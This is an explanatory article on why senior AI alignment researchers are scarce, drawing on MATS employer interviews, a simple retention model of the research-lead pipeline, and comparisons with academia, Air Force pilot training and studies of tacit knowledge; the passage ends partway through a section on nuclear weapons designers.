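# Mid-career departures and the shortage of senior alignment researchers

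## Who senior alignment researchers are and the evidence that they are scarce

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of it is experimental. Researchers test whether language models deceive their users, try to read a model's internal activity, and design training and monitoring methods that should still work on a model with bad aims. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, evhub rated most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy and security, and most writing about careers covers the two together.

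A senior alignment researcher is someone who can mentor others or work as a research lead, choosing a research direction and supervising the people who pursue it, whatever their own job title. Employers in the field have complained for some years that promising beginners are plentiful but senior people are very hard to find. One proposed explanation is that too many researchers leave in the years after their first jobs, before they become leads. Judging this explanation requires knowing how researchers become senior and how good the evidence of a shortage is.

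### From fellowship to research lead

Many researchers now enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-term training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. The best known is MATS, in Berkeley. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in January 2026 that the median fellow is 27, about 15% of fellows already hold a doctorate, and roughly 7% of those who complete the full application get in (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*).

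A MATS fellow might be a 27-year-old machine learning engineer. Under the format on MATS's *Winter 2026* page, she spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with one or more mentors, who gradually give her more independence. She learns to turn a loose question into an experiment and to finish something other people can read. She also gets a reference from a researcher whom employers know. If she does well, she can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to Kidd, about 75% of fellows go on to one.

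In her first job, an alignment researcher runs experiments for somebody else's research agenda. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that empirical researchers then develop by running many experiments and arguing about the results with others in the field. Early on, they may work on a problem just because they have heard it is useful. At a large AI company, she must also learn to work in an enormous codebase, where, according to the same paper, many developers risk being overwhelmed.

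A few years later she is a mid-career researcher, which here means someone roughly two to eight years past a first paid alignment job who is not yet an established lead. She now designs her own follow-up experiments and often predicts their results correctly. She may be mentoring a fellow or a new colleague and learning how much help is too much. She is also acquiring research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and know when to stop. Teichman, in MATS's *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, called it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill in technical safety work. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which she could not fully write down.

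A research lead is responsible for a team's work. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses in AI safety, gives a composite profile of the role based on conversations with employers. The research lead it describes can take a study from scoping and choice of method through to publication, asks questions that open up new directions, and is a recognised expert with a network of collaborators. Many good researchers never reach this level, and yams and colleagues expected that some would never lead a team. A few reach it very quickly. Kidd called people like Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who were defining parts of the field while still very young, "prodigies". The two-to-eight-year window is a convention, and no one has published data on how long researchers usually take to reach this level.

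Many sources use "mid-career" to describe experienced entrants, people who join AI safety after years in another profession, rather than researchers already in the field. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked for more "mid-career professionals", meaning experienced managers who could oversee AI-generated work and coordinate teams. The forum post *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* uses the term for people with established careers elsewhere, and suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop might teach them enough AI safety to start. The advisory service Successif offers help to "mid-career and senior professionals" who want to move into AI risk work. A shortage of experienced entrants calls for better recruitment, while a loss of mid-career researchers is a retention problem, so we can learn little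 about one group from evidence about the other.

### What employers told MATS

The fullest accounts of the shortage come from two rounds of interviews by MATS. For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews that winter and spring, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. Kidd later said that the team had sought the most senior safety person it could reach at every AI safety organisation that was hiring, but the published list of interviewees also includes funders, strategists and policy experts. The write-up summarises the consensus without counts, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees held a given opinion.

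The team began the study to check an existing claim that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back. They found the claim only partly accurate, as it applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership. Even there, skill with people often mattered more than fresh insight. Small organisations usually formed around a founder who had more ideas than the staff could pursue.

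The team sorted researchers into three types to describe what employers did want. Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, which creates new lines of research. Iterators are strong empirical researchers who advance existing lines through fast cycles of experiment. Amplifiers know enough of the science to be useful researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects. One MATS research manager, who wrote the forum post *About my job*, had spent ten years as a technical product manager in capital markets, and so is both an Amplifier and an experienced entrant. The types become less distinct with seniority, and a research lead generally needs some of the strengths of at least two.

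Demand in 2024 varied with the kind of organisation:

| Organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Almost no organisations were looking for Connectors, though most would have made an exception for one with a strong record. A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. That seems right, and it limits what any survey of employers can show, because each employer knows which posts it would fill next but has little reason to think about the lead who would have started a different organisation. Another commenter,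 from Anthropic's interpretability team, disputed the top row of the table, saying that the team regarded managers as its most important hire and was finding the post hard to fill.

For the second study, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS had picked their organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and only a few were in governance. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions. Iterators were still the most wanted for technical research, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too. According to a follow-up comment under the study, the large companies were now looking for people closer to a blend of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with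 extreme research taste.

Kidd reads the trend a little differently. He expects Amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two, though he says this rests on his own predictions about AI progress. So MATS has two forecasts of which senior skill will run short. It has not formally checked how the 2024 study held up, and the people interviewed for that study disagreed about future needs. In both forecasts, demand shifts from people who mainly carry out experiments towards people who can direct them, the kind of ability our engineer acquires in mid-career.

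### How a shortage of supervisors could keep itself going

Teichman's study is most useful for explaining why organisations with money and unmet needs still turn away talented applicants. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. The field's mentoring capacity is the total number of juniors its existing leads can mentor well. An organisation that has used up its share can't take on a hire who needs training, or risk discovering after six months that it chose badly. It therefore becomes what Teichman calls hyper-selective, hiring only people who can work with very little supervision and relying above all on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate.

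Beginners learn to work independently by doing research under supervision, but employers want them to be independent before agreeing to supervise them. Fellowships help somewhat by giving newcomers practice and a mentor's reference. But several organisations told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. If too few juniors get the experience they need to become senior, mentoring capacity stays low, and the next group of juniors faces the same obstacle. Teichman documents the early steps of this cycle from interviews. The claim that blocking juniors today leads to a shortage of research leads some years later is an inference, and nobody has followed a cohort for long enough to test it.

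Figures for how many junior people one mentor or manager can support differ widely. MATS's *Program Talent Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, gives more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors per cohort, or about two fellows to a mentor. In the comments on the 2024 study, one of its authors estimated that a new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Kidd mentions managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them, and one in alignment at Anthropic with 18. These figures are more consistent than they look, because someone who gives each of 18 reports an hour a week spends close to half the working week on it and can hardly train anybody from scratch. Teams that flat can function only if their members work mostly without supervision. Kidd describes the same pressure in fast-growing organisations, where the main question about candidates is whether they are good enough to justify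 the extra management and can soon take on some of it.

Mentoring capacity may not be the only constraint. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's study had room to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. Part of a lead's work can also go to someone else. 80,000 Hours argues that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that experience managing projects or coaching executives can be enough preparation. Google DeepMind already separates people managers from research leads, and MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. This frees leads from much of the administration and personal support, so they can supervise more people, but they are still needed to judge which experiment to run next.

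### How much of the evidence is independent

BlueDot separately spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They reported the same main difficulty, which was finding people who can own and lead work without supervision. Since relatively few people have five or more years in AI safety, these employers look for strong records on similar projects outside the field and signs that the candidate cares about AI risk. This is some evidence that there is a shortage and that experienced entrants can relieve it. BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course as the way in, which is a reason for a little caution about its emphasis on people who lack only "context".

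*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) is the widest survey of the written evidence, covering the posts and documents Zurek could find from roughly the previous three years. Like Teichman, she concludes that technical research has strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. She also noticed that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Those programmes left places unused while turning applicants away, which suggests that supervision is not the only thing in short supply. Selectors may be setting the bar too high or choosing badly among thousands of applications.

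Zurek had been around AI safety for four months when she published, and she warns that her review, outside the part on grantmaking, leans heavily on Kidd and MATS. Kidd also gave her feedback on the draft, scoped and edited the 2024 study, and gave direction to the 2025 one. The 80,000 Hours article grew out of a conversation with him. The five sources therefore largely reflect one well-connected organisation's view of the field, and their agreement adds very little evidence. MATS trains researchers and raises money to do so, which gives it a stake in the idea that talent is scarce. But it also talks to more employers than almost anyone else, so its view could well be correct.

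Other evidence of a shortage is mixed. In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) lists the people they found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The list does not include senior researchers. The article is a short newsletter for job hunters and covers many kinds of organisations, and an employer who has given up advertising for research leads might not mention them. Even so, a severe shortage should have shown up somewhere in the 38 answers.

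By contrast, two reports from the second half of 2026 suggest a shortage. Beth Barnes (no connection with the survey) founded METR, a nonprofit of about 35 people that tests the abilities of advanced AI models. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but that a lack of people limited its growth, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to a summary in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) found that proposed laws requiring outside audits of AI companies would need more skilled auditors than exist, and that training them could take longer than legislators realise. Both reports concern testing and auditing more than alignment research itself, but they are relevant because they come from outside the training programmes and because auditing organisations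 would recruit some of the same experienced people.

This evidence makes it likely that organisations struggle to hire people who can lead technical research. The size of the shortage is unknown, since nobody has counted senior alignment researchers or the posts open to them. Its cause is disputed. One view is that losses compound, because each mid-career researcher who leaves might have become a lead and trained several more. Another is that beginners join the field faster than people can gain experience, and that there are too few jobs in which to gain it. Most of those who leave may also take another job in the field, in which case the field keeps their experience. AI progress could also affect the shortage, if AI tools take over part of a lead's work or if little time remains for today's juniors to become senior.

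## The case that mid-career departures compound the shortage

The compounding argument rests on the premise that research leads train most of the people who later become research leads. If a researcher leaves the field two years before she would have become a lead, the field therefore also loses the leads she would have trained, and the leads they would have trained. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as it applies to alignment research. Adam Gleave and Ryan Kidd made the part about mentors, but not the part about departures.

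### What Gleave and Kidd argued

In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other global catastrophes, took questions on an online forum. Gleave, an AI safety researcher and one of the managers, estimated that most organisations in the field could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring their staff adequately. A larger pool of applicants would let them choose better people, but would not necessarily lead them to hire more. At those growth rates, an organisation would double in size in about seven years at the slowest and just under three at the fastest.

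His reason was that research is hard to teach to many people at once. The only successful methods he had seen were forms of apprenticeship, such as doctorates, residencies and places on a team of more experienced researchers. Senior staff could support more juniors by having them advise one another, but he doubted that this would more than double the growth rate. Organisations that had grown faster, such as software start-ups, had mostly hired people who already had the skills.

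Gleave's median guess was that steady growth of this kind would overtake the growth in the supply of talent within three to seven years, so by the end of 2027 at the latest. That had not happened five years later, when employers Teichman interviewed for MATS Research still faced the same bottleneck.

Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, wanted the field to pursue more research agendas side by side, partly because time might be short and partly because agendas with different weaknesses are unlikely to fail together. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of good research leads. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had gone a long time without hiring, then hired five people as soon as one particular researcher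 joined.

Kidd thought research leads were much harder to find than other research staff. Programming bootcamps such as MLAB and ARENA could run at scale because they need machine learning tutors, who are abundant, rather than alignment researchers. A lead needs a considered view of how AI could go wrong and how a given line of research would help, which bootcamps do not teach. Alignment research produces few clear results that would show a team it has chosen a bad direction, so the team relies heavily on the lead's judgement. As a remedy, Kidd proposed good mentors and a cohort of peers. Mentors give quick feedback, steer people away from predictable mistakes and pass on knowledge they have never written down.

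His evidence is anecdotal, and he helps run a mentoring programme. Still, his is the clearest statement of the view that a shortage of leads limits the field and that existing leads are the best way to produce more.

Neither Gleave nor Kidd discussed people leaving. To reach a conclusion about departures, one has to assume that the field trains most of its new leads itself, since an organisation that can hire leads from elsewhere loses much less when a mid-career researcher goes. One must also assume that the people who leave had a real chance of becoming leads, that they leave the field instead of moving to another employer within it, and that nobody at the same stage is ready to replace them. Any of these factual assumptions could be wrong. A small model shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

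### A model of the pipeline

The model tracks one quantity, the number of research leads. Each year some leads stop work, and some of the people recruited several years earlier become leads:

L(t+1) = (1 − d) · L(t) + a · p · s^k · L(t − k)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L(t) | Research leads in year t | – |
| d | Share of leads lost each year | 0.1 |
| a | Recruits each lead trains per year | 1 |
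| s | Annual retention among people who are not yet leads | 0.9 or 0.8 |
| k | Years from recruit to lead | 5 |
| p | Share of those still in the field after k years who become leads | 0.4 |

The first term on the right counts the leads who stay, and the second counts new leads. Each of the *L*(*t* − *k*) leads from *k* years ago took on *a* recruits, a fraction *s*^*k* of those recruits are still in the field, and a fraction *p* of those who remain become leads. The values are round numbers chosen to show how the model behaves. Nobody has measured most of them for alignment research, and the only retention figures are rough ones from fellowship alumni.

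In a hypothetical field, 100 leads take on a total of 100 recruits this year. If 90% of the recruits stay each year, 59 are left after five years, and 24 of those become leads. If 80% stay each year, 33 are left and 13 become leads. Lowering annual retention by ten percentage points therefore cuts the number of new leads by almost half.

If the number of leads multiplies by the same factor g every year, the equation becomes g = 1 − d + a · p · s^k / g^k, which a spreadsheet can solve by trial. At 90% retention, the number of leads grows by about 6.9% a year. Adding 24 leads for every 100 and losing 10 would give 14%, but growth is slower because this year's new leads were recruited five years ago, when there were fewer leads to recruit them. At 80% retention, growth falls to about 1.9% a year.

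A lead who has a 10% chance of leaving each year stays for ten years on average and trains ten recruits. Over a career, one lead trains a · p · s^k / d recruits who become leads themselves.

| Annual retention | Still in the field after five years | New leads per lead, over a career | Yearly growth in leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 3.10 | 9.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 2.36 | 6.9% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.31 | 1.9% |
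| 70% | 17% | 0.67 | −2.4% |

Leads no longer replace themselves when the third column falls below 1, which happens at about 76% retention with these values. This threshold depends on the other assumptions, so it is not an estimate of where the real field would start to shrink. If each lead trained two recruits a year, a field with 80% retention would grow by 7.9%, faster than a field with 90% retention and one recruit per lead.

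Even at 90% retention, the number of leads in the illustration grows more slowly than the slowest-growing organisations in Gleave's estimated range, though the comparison is rough. For the number of leads to grow by 10% a year, each lead would have to train about 1.4 recruits annually. For 30% growth, each would have to train more than six, which is hard to reconcile with apprenticeship. An organisation that kept growing at 30% would therefore have to hire many leads who are already trained or give each lead more people to supervise.

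### Why later exits cost more

The equation multiplies intake by annual retention five times, once for every year a recruit must stay. Raising annual retention by 1%, say from 90% to 90.9%, therefore yields about as many extra leads as recruiting 5% more people. If retention fell from 90% to 80%, each lead would have to train 80% more recruits for the field to get back to its old growth rate.

Losing a mid-career researcher also does more damage than losing a new recruit. At 90% retention, a new recruit has a 24% chance of becoming a lead. Someone who has stayed four years has only one more year to get through, and her chance is 36%. Her departure means 0.36 fewer leads on average and, since each lead goes on to produce 2.36 others, about 0.85 fewer in the next generation. A new recruit's departure means 0.24 fewer leads and 0.56 fewer in the next generation.

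These figures probably understate how much the loss from a departure grows with experience, because the model gives everyone who lasts five years the same 40% chance of becoming a lead. In reality, colleagues can often tell by the fourth year who is likely to lead a team. Such a person's chance may be far higher than 36%, while the chance for someone who has plainly reached her limit as an individual researcher may be close to zero. The loss therefore depends heavily on who leaves. Low retention does little harm to the supply if most of those who leave would not have become leads, but the harm is greater than the averages suggest if rich companies outside the field hire away the best researchers first.

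The arithmetic also doesn't favour keeping mid-career people over the leads the field already has. Cutting the yearly loss of leads from 10% to 9% raises growth from 6.9% to 7.5%, while raising the retention of everyone else from 90% to 91% raises it to 7.4%. But a field growing at this rate has between three and four people in training for every lead, so the second improvement means persuading several times as many people to stay. Keeping one established lead adds roughly as much to growth as keeping four researchers from earlier in the pipeline. Concentrating on mid-career researchers therefore makes sense only if they are more likely to leave or easier to keep.

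### One bad year and a lasting fall

Whether a shortage grows after people leave depends on whether the exits continue. Suppose retention drops from 90% to 80% for one year, perhaps because a funder closes, and then recovers. Each of the five cohorts in training loses an extra ninth of its members. Fewer people than usual become leads over the next five years, and the number of leads falls to a little over 6% below where it would have been. The gap then settles at about 5% and stays there. Growth returns to 6.9% a year, which leaves the field about nine months behind.

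A lasting fall in retention is much worse because it also lowers the growth rate, but the damage takes time to appear. People who are close to becoming leads when retention falls have already stayed through most of the years in which they might have left, so the first groups to become leads afterwards are nearly full size. One year after a permanent drop in retention from 90% to 80%, there are only 2% fewer leads than there would otherwise have been, and after five years there are 18% fewer. An organisation that judged its retention by its current number of senior staff would notice the problem late.

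### Whether mentors limit intake

Losses compound in the model because recruits are proportional to leads. They would not compound if something else set the number of recruits, such as the money available for junior posts or the number of students who take an interest in AI risk. With a steady 100 recruits a year, the number of leads settles at 236 if retention is 90% and at 131 if it is 80%. That 45% loss is large, but it does not keep growing. If recruits increase by a fixed percentage every year for outside reasons, leads eventually increase by the same percentage whatever the retention rate, although lower retention still leaves fewer of them.

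The table compares the two versions of the model over time, showing the shortfall in leads after retention falls permanently from 90% to 80%. In both versions, the field was growing by 6.9% a year before the fall. In the right-hand column, the number of recruits keeps growing at that rate.

| Years after the fall | Leads limit intake | Something else sets intake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
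| 10 | 36% | 33% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% |

For the first five years the columns match, because everyone who could become a lead in that time has already been recruited. After ten years they differ by three points. Compounding takes at least one full generation of leads to make any difference, and at least two to make a large one. Over the periods that most alignment organisations plan for, nearly all of the harm in the model comes directly from losing people who had almost finished their training. Someone who expects a decisive change in AI within ten years can therefore ignore the compounding but still has to account for the departures.

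Kidd's memo supports both versions of the model for alignment, at different stages. By his account, leads do not limit entry to the field, since bootcamps can prepare contributors without them. Contributors need leads later, for close supervision as they learn to choose and direct research. The unfilled fellowship places noted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* fit this account. So a "recruit" in the model should mean someone who has obtained a properly supervised research job, and the compounding version is more plausible for those jobs than for fellowships or courses.

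Even there, the equation overstates the loss in one respect, because it fixes how many new people a lead takes on each year. Mentoring capacity is more naturally a limit on how many people a lead can train at once, so each departure frees a place. If leads immediately fill that place with a beginner, growth at 80% retention is nearly 3% rather than 1.9%. The beginner only partly makes up for the departure, because they have to start the five years from the beginning. Beginners also need more attention than people in their fourth year, so the benefit of refilling a place would be smaller than this estimate.

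Leads also have some control over how many people they train. In *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work*, mariushobbhahn (2022) asked how senior people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, should divide their time between mentoring and direct work. More mentoring helps a community grow in the long run, but some problems need the attention of its best people now. He was very unsure of the answer. In the model, more mentoring raises *a* and makes departures easier to bear, but it also takes time away from research, which the model does not count.

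Some people become leads without having been trained by one. In the discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, a commenter pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers by then had more support than those founders did. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone and that an organisation's structure and mentoring were large advantages. The commenter's point still limits the argument, because if even a few people a year become leads by themselves, the pool cannot shrink to nothing however poor retention is. In a small field, those few may be a sizeable share of all new leads.

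### Professors who produce professors

Academic science has a similar structure, since professors train the doctoral students from whom universities choose the next professors. In *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (MIT working paper, 2013; journal version, 2014), Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue described this using R0, the basic reproductive number from epidemiology. For a disease, R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For academia, they counted the new PhDs that one professor produces over a career, which came to 7.8 in American engineering.

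If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those 7.8 graduates can replace the professor, so only 12.8% of graduates can become professors in the United States. The corresponding figures in the alignment model, at 90% retention, are ten recruits per lead and a 24% chance of becoming a lead.

Departures affect the two settings differently, despite the similar numbers. A university with one vacant chair and seven qualified candidates can still fill the chair if three of them go into industry. Those three may have been the best candidates, but the number of professors does not change. In the alignment model nothing limits the number of lead posts, so each additional researcher who stays has the same 40% chance of becoming a lead. If posts were scarce, p would fall as more people stayed, and better retention would mostly lengthen the queue. The compounding argument therefore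 depends on organisations being willing to take on more leads if they could find them. The vacancies that employers describe suggest that this is at least partly true of alignment.

A critique in Discover also objected to the calculation because many PhD graduates, perhaps most, do not want to become professors and so never compete for the posts. If trainees often choose other careers, each professor must produce more than one graduate just to keep the profession at its current size, so a high R0 need not mean that universities train too many people. Larson and his co-authors had noted that some graduates opt out, but did not estimate how many. The alignment model accounts for people opting out with s and p. A lead who trains ten recruits may be training too many people or barely enough, depending on how many stay and go on to lead.

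### Fighter squadrons that run short of experienced pilots

The US Air Force has worried for decades about almost exactly the problem the compounding argument describes. New fighter pilots leave flying school able to handle the aircraft but not to fight in it. They learn to fight in an operational squadron, where a more experienced pilot always supervises them in the air. Until recently the Air Force could not hire experienced pilots from outside, but its own could leave for the airlines once their service commitment ended. Lara (2024), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, calls this a closed-entry, open-exit system.

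Taylor, Moore and Roll studied the problem for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *The Air Force Pilot Shortage* (2000). Since 1997, nearly 70% of pilots reaching the end of their first commitment had left, and the Air Force was losing three pilots for every two it trained. Planners could replace them only with beginners. They examined what would happen in squadrons that were fully staffed but had fewer experienced pilots.

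A squadron can fly only so many training flights a month, and a beginner needs about 500 hours in the aircraft to count as experienced. When more than about 60% of a squadron's pilots are experienced, beginners can get their share of the flying. Below that level, the remaining experienced pilots must fly extra missions to supervise everyone else, which uses up hours the beginners need. If only a third are experienced, each beginner gets about 13 hours a month instead of 17 and takes over 42 months to become experienced instead of 32. If only a quarter are experienced, it takes four years.

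Taylor and his co-authors then projected these effects forward, assuming that 370 new fighter pilots joined each year. If beginners had kept learning at the normal speed, the experienced share would have fallen from 50% and levelled off between 40% and 45%. When the researchers allowed for slower learning, the share kept falling and dropped below 25% within the ten years projected. They call this a "slippery slope", because slow learning keeps the squadron inexperienced, which slows learning further.

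The pipeline model leaves out this effect because it holds k, the time to seniority, at five years however few leads there are. If a shortage of leads stretched that time to seven years, growth at 90% retention would fall from 6.9% to 4.3%, with no increase in annual departures. People would have two more years in which to leave before qualifying. Whether this happens in alignment is unknown, but a junior researcher who gets half an hour a week with her supervisor instead of three hours will probably take longer to develop research taste.

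In a later RAND study, *Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program*, Walsh, Taylor and Ausink (2019) looked at the opposite remedy, recruiting more beginners to make up for the losses. They simulated squadrons of 40 pilots, using records from a fighter wing in South Carolina. With each aircraft flying 13 times a month, a squadron that received six new pilots a year had six a year become experienced. When it received eight, only four a year did, and when it received ten, only two did. The experienced share of the squadron fell from 55% to 46% and then to 40%. More flying helped up to a point. At 15 flights a month per aircraft, seven pilots a year became experienced when the squadron received eight beginners, but only four did when it received ten.

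This result is so dramatic partly because every pilot in the simulation leaves the squadron after 32 months. In the basic case a beginner needs about 27 months to qualify, so a fairly small delay pushes many of them past the deadline. Alignment has no such rule, and a researcher who develops slowly can usually stay another year if her funding lasts. But supervision is a shared resource in both fields. Once it is fully used, an extra beginner gets some only by taking it from the others. In 1999 the Air Force responded by planning for 330 new fighter pilots a year instead of 370, even though it was short of pilots. The alignment employers who turn down promising juniors because nobody can supervise them are making a similar choice, which protects the people already in training but makes the next generation smaller.

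The Air Force could instead let beginners gain experience in part-time Guard and Reserve squadrons, where over 95% of pilots were already experienced. Taylor and his co-authors calculated that sending 40 beginners a year there would nearly eliminate the slowdown in learning. Better retention would also help, since it adds experienced pilots directly, whereas recruitment at first adds only beginners.

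Lara described another loop, in which the shortage itself causes departures. Experienced pilots in overloaded squadrons burn out and leave, and those who remain have even more people to train. In the pipeline model, d would then rise as leads become scarcer. The backlog also delays beginners. By August 2023, more than 900 people were waiting to start pilot training, and about a quarter of them had already waited over nine months.

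Yet the Air Force's overall shortage did not grow out of control. RAND's 2000 study put it at over 1,200 pilots in 1999 and projected about 2,000 by 2002. According to Lara, it exceeded 2,000 in 2020 and stood at 1,900 in late 2022. Planners had kept the cockpits full by filling only about 70% of the staff posts meant for pilots, so that as many experienced people as possible could keep flying and teaching. The feedback RAND modelled may well be real, but an employer that anticipates it can contain it for decades without ending the shortage.

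## What an experienced researcher takes away besides working hours

Alignment research has no unit of experience like the flying hours the US Air Force can count for its pilots, and headcount can mislead. A team that loses a researcher in her third year and hires a graduate a month later has as many people as before, but it may take years before it can do as much sound research and train as many beginners.

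An experienced researcher contributes five things besides her working hours. She runs experiments well and has the research taste to choose between them. She remembers what the team tried and abandoned, and she knows its code, tools and models. She supervises less experienced colleagues. Other researchers trust her, so they build on her results and hire people she recommends. Her team loses most of this when she leaves, but the field may keep it if she does alignment research elsewhere.

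| What she had | Does she take it to another alignment employer? |
|---|---|
| Skill and research taste | Yes, though less of it applies if she changes research area |
| Memory of failed attempts | Yes, but a duty of confidentiality may stop her sharing it |
| Knowledge of one team's code and models | Mostly no |
| Supervision of others | She can supervise again once she has settled in, but her old juniors lose her |
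| Trust | Mostly yes |

Much of what an experienced researcher knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, so her team can't recover all of it by reading her notes after she leaves.

### Where the idea of tacit knowledge comes from

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. He observed that a skilled person relies on many small details without paying attention to them, and often cannot say what they are. Paying attention to them can spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts to think about her fingers.

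Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi described how an apprentice learns by watching a master and copying him. The apprentice picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not know he is following. He has to trust the master's way of working before he can judge it for himself. If the master leaves too early, the apprentice cannot learn these unstated rules from written instructions, because the master could not have written them down.

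Polanyi's argument was philosophical. Harry Collins, a sociologist, went into laboratories to see whether it described what scientists actually do.

### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The following year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The laser was modest in size, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

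Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using journal articles, unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or hired someone who had worked there. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of know-how between laboratories, and in four of them a person had moved for a long period.

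Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles gave enough detail to prove the laser worked but never enough for others to replicate it. British university groups competed too, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. But full openness would not have solved the problem, because the people with working lasers did not entirely understand them. One Canadian scientist realised, only because of his earlier experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had considered unimportant. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up without finding out why.

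### Measuring the quality of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) later followed an experiment with a numerical measure of success. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, is higher the more slowly its vibrations die away after it starts ringing. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

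In the summer of 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They believed him because they had watched him work. He came back the next summer with another crystal, and after another week the team measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

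Some of what they learned can be stated in a sentence, once somebody knows it matters. Chekhov hung the crystal on fine silk thread, whereas the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread short. In exploratory runs he pumped out less air, which halved the waiting time. Other details were harder to describe. A Russian book had already mentioned that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, but no one could specify the amount. Chekhov greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists discovered by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin. An experienced member of the team judged the amount by the faint track left on the crystal.

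The Glasgow team leader thought the main lesson was patience. His group would run the experiment for a morning, get the same value several times and be tempted to accept it, whereas Chekhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a value.

Collins listed five reasons why an expert's knowledge may fail to reach a learner:

- The expert keeps it back, or has no room for it in a published article.
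- The expert and the learner think different details are important, so one does not mention what the other does not think to ask.
- The expert can show it but cannot describe it.
- The expert does something that matters without realising that it does.
- Nobody understands the ability well enough to put it into words, as with speaking one's native language.

A researcher who writes careful notes before leaving a job can pass on the details she knows are important. She can do much less about the ones she has never thought to write down, and her successor may not know to ask about them until something goes wrong months later.

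A good team could work out a method for sapphire without personal contact, though several others had failed. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication, using tungsten wire.

### When a generation of weapons designers leaves

The laboratories Collins studied could always telephone an expert. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would happen if there were no experts left to call. They drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprinted the paper in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

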